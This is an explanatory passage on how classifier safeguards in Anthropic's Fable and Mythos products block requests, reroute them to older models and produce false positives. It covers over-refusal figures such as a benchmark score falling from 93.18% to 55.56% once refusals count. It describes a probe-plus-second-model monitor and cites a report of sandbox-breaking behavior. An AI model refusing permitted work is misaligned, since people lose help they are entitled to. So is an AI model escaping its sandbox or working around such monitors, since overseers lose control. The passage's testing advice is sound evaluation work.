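Some of the refusals that users see come from separate systems, as Jordan found with Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The distances between concepts are therefore identical in both products, but a security researcher could get an answer from Mythos and be blocked on Fable.

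*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Fable's classifiers block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. An older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A tester who overlooked this would record the older models' replies, including their confusions, as Fable's.

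Anthropic describes the cybersecurity safeguard for version 5.1 in more detail. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second language model. The second model's verdict, together with the probe's, determines whether the conversation is blocked. The geometry of the first model's activations might therefore predict which harmless requests the probe will pass on, but it can't predict which of those the second model will clear, because that depends on different weights.

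Anthropic accepts some of these false positives deliberately. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the classifier's safety margin includes requests that are very likely harmless. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it. In its own tests, this reduced biology-related switches to Opus 5, a less capable model, by about 85%. The update changed the classifier but not Fable 5, so a forecast based on Fable 5's activations would have stayed the same. Classifier changes can also increase false positives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

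Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably false positives. But a count of blocks includes correct ones, and it doesn't measure what share of harmless requests the classifiers still stop.

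Outside testers have had trouble distinguishing the model's behavior from the effects of its safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. A tester who attributed those refusals to the model rather than its safeguards would conclude that the model confuses ordinary science with dangerous research.

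A developer can avoid this mistake by running the second set of prompts on the model twice, first with its outside safeguards switched off and then with them on. The first run tests the geometric forecast. The difference between the runs shows how many errors the safeguards add or prevent, and a forecast of what users will experience has to include a separate prediction of that difference.
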